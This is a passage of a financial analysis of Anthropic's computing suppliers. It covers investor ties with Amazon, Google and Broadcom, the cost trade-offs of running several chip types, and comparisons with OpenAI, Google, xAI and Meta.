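Amazon, Google and Microsoft each rent computing capacity to Anthropic, own part of it, buy its models and sell competing AI products. Anthropic calls these ties "multifaceted and complex" in its prospectus. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns investors that the three companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" when capacity is short. They may also learn enough about Anthropic's operations and computing needs to help them compete with it.

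Some of the suppliers' investment in Anthropic depends on Anthropic using their capacity. Zinner reports that Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares under its April 2026 agreement and will provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion installments, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements. If Anthropic threatened to slow its move onto Amazon's capacity, it would put that funding at risk.

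Google's terms depend more on Anthropic's growth. Google bought about $10 billion of shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more through 2030, subject to revenue targets and to conditions in Anthropic's computing agreements with other companies. Fortune (2026) had put the conditional part at $30 billion. Google can defer the money tied to revenue if Anthropic misses a target, so Anthropic could lose access to funding when it is most likely to need help making its minimum payments.

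But these investments also give the suppliers a reason to treat Anthropic well. Amazon holds notes that convert into 1.84 billion Anthropic shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) values them at about $152.8 billion at the offering price of $83, more than Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon through 2036. It would therefore make little sense for Amazon to harm Anthropic in a dispute over chip prices.

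Amazon's stake in Anthropic doesn't mean Amazon will offer it discounts. The companies' agreements cap the stake at 12% unless Amazon waives the limit. At that cap, for every dollar of discount, Amazon would lose a dollar of revenue and recover at most about 12 cents through its shares.

The suppliers have little formal control over Anthropic. Google's stake is capped at 14.99%. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting shares as "primarily strategic business partners", and its founders have just over half of the votes on most matters. Any influence the suppliers have comes mainly from their contracts and their control of the chips.

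Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission raised similar concerns in January 2025, before most of these contracts existed, in a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received shares, certain rights to revenue, and varying rights to be consulted or to limit the AI developers' dealings with others. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that such deals could make switching more expensive and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lacked. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

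When the study came out, Anthropic had two such partners, Amazon and Google, and could play them against each other. OpenAI couldn't do the same because it then depended mainly on Microsoft. Anthropic has added suppliers since, but most of the new ones have also become investors. Cape Fear Advisors counts seven suppliers that together bought $26.0 billion of stock alongside the public offering. They paid the public price, so the purchase was not a hidden discount.

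### What all four kinds of chip have in common

TSMC makes the main processors for Google's, Amazon's, Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. It also does much of the packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Nearly all of that memory, which consists of stacked chips called high-bandwidth memory, comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

If an earthquake or a blockade stopped production in Taiwan, Anthropic would lose new deliveries of all four kinds of chip. A milder shortage would also weaken its bargaining position. Amazon can't take over work from Nvidia at short notice if TSMC has no spare capacity to make more Trainium chips. And if memory makers raise their prices, all four chip companies face higher costs, so Anthropic can't avoid the increase by switching between them.

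Diversification protects Anthropic from problems at a single chip company, such as a design flaw or a late product. Ashish Nadkarni, an analyst at the research firm IDC, made a similar point to Business Insider about swings in Nvidia's supply. Anthropic gets this protection even if no supplier lowers its price.

### Anthropic Direct and the in-house chip

Anthropic is trying to depend less on the big cloud providers through its leasing programme, Anthropic Direct. Its partners find the land and power and run the sites. Forlini reports that Anthropic expects the programme to take a growing share of its spending and to bring "long-term economic advantages". It should also let Anthropic keep more information from its rivals Amazon and Google, since they would not be operating the servers.

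Much of the plan depends on Broadcom, which will supply TPUs and finance part of the rent. Under an agreement worth up to $42 billion, Broadcom accepts notes in place of quarterly lease payments. This could give Anthropic flexibility when cash is short, but it would be expensive. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach, and according to Rijo the interest is added to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic put off $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one.

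A group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance another part. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new entity that will buy Broadcom's accelerators and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom will guarantee part of the equipment's later value, up to the amount owed to the lenders with first claim on the equipment. This will partly protect the lenders if the chips lose value faster than expected.

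Broadcom would then supply and lease chips to Anthropic and lend it the money to lease them. Anthropic tells investors that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026). Broadcom is a safer partner than Google in one respect, because it doesn't sell a rival to Claude. But the chips are still Google's TPUs, and if they come to supply most of Anthropic's computing, as 22V Research expects, a threat by Anthropic to switch to other chips will be hard to believe.

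Broadcom could also lose a great deal if Anthropic stopped paying, because it could be left with unpaid notes and a guarantee on used chips that few other companies are set up to run. That gives Anthropic some power to renegotiate if it gets into financial trouble, though as a debtor rather than as a customer with a better alternative.

Anthropic is also designing its own chip. The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude's Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors* reports that the company is finding out how much its models can help. A credible design could help in negotiations years before the chip is ready, because suppliers would have to consider how much business they might lose. Anthropic would still need a factory, high-bandwidth memory and probably an experienced design partner. Choosing Broadcom, as OpenAI did, would shift some of Anthropic's dependence from Google to Broadcom.

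## Do the savings outweigh the cost of running several kinds of chip?

Even if no supplier offers a discount, using several kinds of chip lets Anthropic run each job on the cheapest suitable chip, get more chips than one maker could supply, and keep Claude online when a supplier fails. But Anthropic also has to pay for extra engineers, leave some chips idle when work can't move to them, and test more before each release. Anthropic hasn't published figures for these benefits or costs. The costs are probably modest for a company of its size, and in 2026 the extra capacity was probably worth more than any saving per chip.

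### The break-even point

Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini, or $22.4 billion a year at that rate. Suppose that supporting several kinds of chip takes 600 extra engineers at $1 million each a year and leaves 3% of capacity idle (all three figures are invented). The engineers would cost $0.6 billion a year and the idle capacity about $0.67 billion. Using several kinds of chip would then have to save $1.27 billion a year, or 5.7% of the computing bill, to break even.

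A company a hundredth the size would spend $224 million a year on computing. With the same 600 engineers, its extra costs would be $607 million, or 2.7 times its whole computing bill, so no saving on chips could cover them. The table applies the same assumptions to Anthropic's bill at different dates, using figures from the research firm Sacra for 2025 and the third quarter of 2026.

| Company and period | Computing bill, yearly rate | Engineers | Idle capacity | Saving needed |
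|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented small company | $0.224bn | 268% | 3% | 271% |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2025 | $5.8bn | 10.3% | 3% | 13.3% |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $22.4bn | 2.7% | 3% | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $39.5bn | 1.5% | 3% | 4.5% |

Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, reached a similar conclusion, though he gave no calculation. In the Business Insider report relayed by 凤凰网, he said that other large companies such as OpenAI may also use several kinds of chip, but that smaller ones may not find it worth the effort and investment.

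The small company in the table is an extreme case, because few companies that size write their own kernels. If it ran an existing model on software that others maintain, it might need only six extra engineers, and its break-even point would be 5.7%, the same as Anthropic's. *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) says that moving a model to Trainium can take longer than moving it to Nvidia GPUs but typically takes days. That also suggests that the delay to new releases is small. Anthropic can launch a model on whichever chips are ready first, though with less capacity at the start.

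For Anthropic, idle capacity matters more than engineers' pay. At the third-quarter rate, each extra percentage point of idle chips costs $395 million a year, which would pay for 395 of the hypothetical engineers. So Anthropic probably has more to gain from better scheduling than from having Claude write kernels.

The 3% could also be too low. Suppose Anthropic ran four separate pools of chips, each with an average load of 25 units that typically varied by 2.5. To cover swings of twice that size, each pool would need 5 spare units, or 20 in all. If work could move freely between pools and the four loads varied independently, the swings would partly cancel out and 10 spare units would be enough. In practice, separate pools waste less than in this example, because their loads tend to rise together during working hours and Anthropic can fill quiet hours with research jobs. Its orchestration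 layer is partly meant to make the pools behave more like one, and the company told investors that it took "years of significant investment to build".

### Which chips are cheapest?

The most detailed public comparisons come from SemiAnalysis, which estimates total cost of ownership, meaning the full cost of a chip over its life, including power, networking and housing. The firm sells its research to cloud companies, AI labs and investors, so its customers include both buyers and sellers of these chips. Only subscribers can see the full cost model and check its assumptions.

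Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found in September 2025 that Trainium2 could rival the GB200 on cost for generating text but not for training. By specification, Trainium2 has 36% of the GB200's memory bandwidth and 27% of its 16-bit arithmetic speed. On those figures, Trainium2 is the better buy for both kinds of work if it costs less than 27% as much to use, and the GB200 is if Trainium2 costs more than 36% as much. Using both chips saves money only between those two prices, where Trainium2 is cheaper for generating text and the GB200 is cheaper for training.

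At the same invented price of 30%, consider a company that would spend 100 on GB200s, half on work limited by arithmetic and half on work limited by memory bandwidth. It would spend 97.6 if it used only Trainium2, and 91.4 if it split the work between the two chips. The mix is 6.4% cheaper than Trainium2 alone, just above the 5.7% break-even point. Real results could differ a lot, since Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues warn that chips perform below their specifications in practice.

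Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected Trainium3 to compete equally well with Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. That now looks harder, because Trainium3 has only 22% of Rubin's memory bandwidth and so must cost less than 22% as much to offer more bandwidth per dollar. In May 2026, they still argued that Trainium2 and Trainium3 gave the best performance for their cost in some cases, such as reinforcement learning and serving large batches of requests.

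SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2025 that Google's cost of owning an Ironwood TPU was about 44% below that of a GB200. After Google added its profit margin, an outside customer such as Anthropic would pay up to 30% less than for a GB200. Ironwood has slightly less memory bandwidth, so the saving per unit of bandwidth would be at most about 24%.

The drop from 44% to 30% shows why a low cost of ownership doesn't guarantee an equally low price. Anthropic rents most of its chips, so the owner decides how much of the saving to pass on. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Amazon's operating margin on Bedrock, where Claude accounts for most of the sales, was about 55% in early 2026. Part of that margin comes from a share of Anthropic's revenue. Cheap Trainium chips may therefore have raised Amazon's profits more than they lowered Anthropic's costs.

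Advertised prices are even less useful. When Amazon launched its Trainium2 servers, it claimed they had 30% to 40% better price-performance than its servers with Nvidia's H200, a chip older than the GB200. Anthropic also negotiates its own rates and keeps them secret.

A reliable 24% saving from TPUs would be a reason to use them for everything. Using several kinds of chip makes sense only if each is best at something, or if Anthropic can't get enough of the cheapest one.

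### Why a falling computing bill per dollar of revenue proves little

Anthropic told investors that it aims to keep increasing its revenue per dollar of computing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that the company spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The table adds figures from Sacra and Rijo. Its figure for the third quarter of 2025 is calculated from the 382% yearly rise in computing costs given in MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

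| Quarter | Revenue | Computing | Computing per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38bn | $0.94bn | $2.51 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38bn | $2.05bn | $1.48 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | $0.72 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | $0.48 |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | $0.58 |

This ratio can fall without any chip getting cheaper, because research costs don't automatically rise with sales. For example, a lab that earns $100 and spends $60 on research computing and $40 on serving customers spends $1 on computing per dollar of revenue. If sales quadruple at the same prices, serving costs rise to $160 and revenue to $400. With research still at $60, the lab spends 55 cents per dollar of revenue.

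Research is a large part of Anthropic's computing bill. Downing estimated that serving customers took less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, or at most about 18 cents per dollar of revenue. Ontiveros and colleagues estimated a gross margin on inference of about 65%, which implies a cost of about 35 cents per dollar. Part of the gap may come from Amazon's fees. When Anthropic sells Claude through Bedrock, it counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and then pays Amazon a share. That share might be part of the margin estimate but not the computing bill.

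The ratio got worse in the third quarter, also for reasons unrelated to the mix of chips, mainly the $5.0 billion spent on short-term computing. If that computing cost 50% more than long-term capacity (an invented figure), buying it all on long contracts would have saved $1.67 billion and brought the ratio back to 48 cents. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without them, the ratio would have been 56 cents instead of 58. Mowshowitz blames slower sales growth partly on users' dislike of several recent Claude models and on data-retention issues with Claude Fable.

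To show that its mix of chips saves money, Anthropic would have to publish what the same model costs to run on each kind of chip and what share of the time each kind sits idle.

### More capacity when chips are scarce

The case for running several kinds of chip is much stronger when a company can't buy enough of any one kind. If Claude costs 35 cents to serve for each dollar of revenue, each extra $1 spent on serving capacity brings in about $2.86, or $1.86 after paying for the computing. The invented costs of running several kinds of chip came to $1.27 billion a year. Anthropic could cover them with about $0.68 billion of serving capacity that it couldn't otherwise have bought, or 3% of its annualized second-quarter bill. This would be true even if the mix saved nothing per chip, as long as customers were waiting to use the capacity.

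The same arithmetic explains why Anthropic was willing to pay so much for short-term computing. At a 50% premium, computing that normally costs $1 would cost $1.50 and still bring in $2.86.

Anthropic would have struggled to get all its computing capacity from one company. Ontiveros and colleagues call Google "the ultimate supply-constrained business" because it needs chips for its own models as well as for its cloud customers. They found that Google was adding much less capacity for selling Claude than Amazon. Microsoft had promised most of its AI computing to OpenAI, and a year-long pause in its data-centre plans had reduced what it could offer in 2027. Amazon was building fastest, but mostly with Trainium, so a developer that couldn't use Trainium would have missed much of the new supply.

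Nvidia's chips are the exception, because dozens of companies rent them out. An Nvidia-only Anthropic could have signed the same deal with SpaceX, but it would also have had to replace the Trainium chips and TPUs it was already using. One million Trainium2 chips match about 360,000 GB200s in memory bandwidth. Anthropic would have been looking for those Nvidia chips when many other companies were too.

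Having several suppliers didn't prevent the shortages of 2026. The shortages were partly Anthropic's choice, since most of its computing was going to research. According to Nolan, Anthropic expects to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as Anthropic Direct comes online. It will then have more chips that it must pay for even when they are idle, which makes the 3% assumption more important.

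### What happens when a supplier fails

On 20 October 2025, a fault in the system that directs traffic to one of AWS's databases disrupted services at its Northern Virginia data centres for much of the day. CNBC reported that week that the outage did not affect Claude, and credited Anthropic's use of several clouds.

That is good evidence for using several cloud companies, but weak evidence for using several kinds of chip. The fault had nothing to do with Trainium, and Nvidia GPUs at two cloud companies would have given the same protection. A business that uses Claude only through Bedrock also benefits less, because it still depends on AWS even if Anthropic's own service stays up.

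If a supplier fails, Anthropic also needs capacity elsewhere to take over the work. Suppose three suppliers each provide a third of its capacity, and serving customers takes 30% of the total. If one supplier failed, the other two could still serve everyone, provided Anthropic paused some research and already had the right models running on their chips. The large share of capacity it uses for research therefore also serves as a reserve. A company that used 90% of its chips to serve customers would have to turn many customers away.

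Using several kinds of chip helps more with problems that last for months, such as the swings in Nvidia's supply that Ashish Nadkarni of IDC had in mind. But in 2026, Nvidia's chips helped Anthropic through a shortage, because SpaceX could supply them long before the TPUs from Broadcom and the GPUs from AMD were due. Anthropic would have been in more trouble if it had replaced Nvidia completely.

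Variety can also make failures harder to diagnose, as it did in August 2025.

### What other AI labs chose

Google trains and serves its Gemini models mainly on its own TPUs. It designs the chip, the compiler and the model together, and it doesn't pay another cloud company's profit margin. This is probably the cheapest arrangement for a company that can afford to develop its own chips, but Google is still short of capacity.

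xAI, the AI lab inside SpaceX, built its Colossus data centres around Nvidia GPUs. It avoided the work of supporting several designs and could build quickly. Its choice had another advantage in 2026, when SpaceX was able to rent the chips to Anthropic. A data centre full of Trainium chips would have had far fewer possible tenants.

OpenAI is the closest comparison, since it also started without its own chips. It relied on Nvidia GPUs for years before turning to AMD and a chip of its own. That supports Luria's view that the largest labs can justify the expense. But AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each if it met certain targets, so the decision to use AMD wasn't based only on the chips' cost and performance.

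Meta, long a very large buyer of Nvidia GPUs, has since made a deal for TPUs that Ontiveros and colleagues describe as massive. Among the large labs that buy chips from others, xAI is now the main one that still depends on Nvidia alone.
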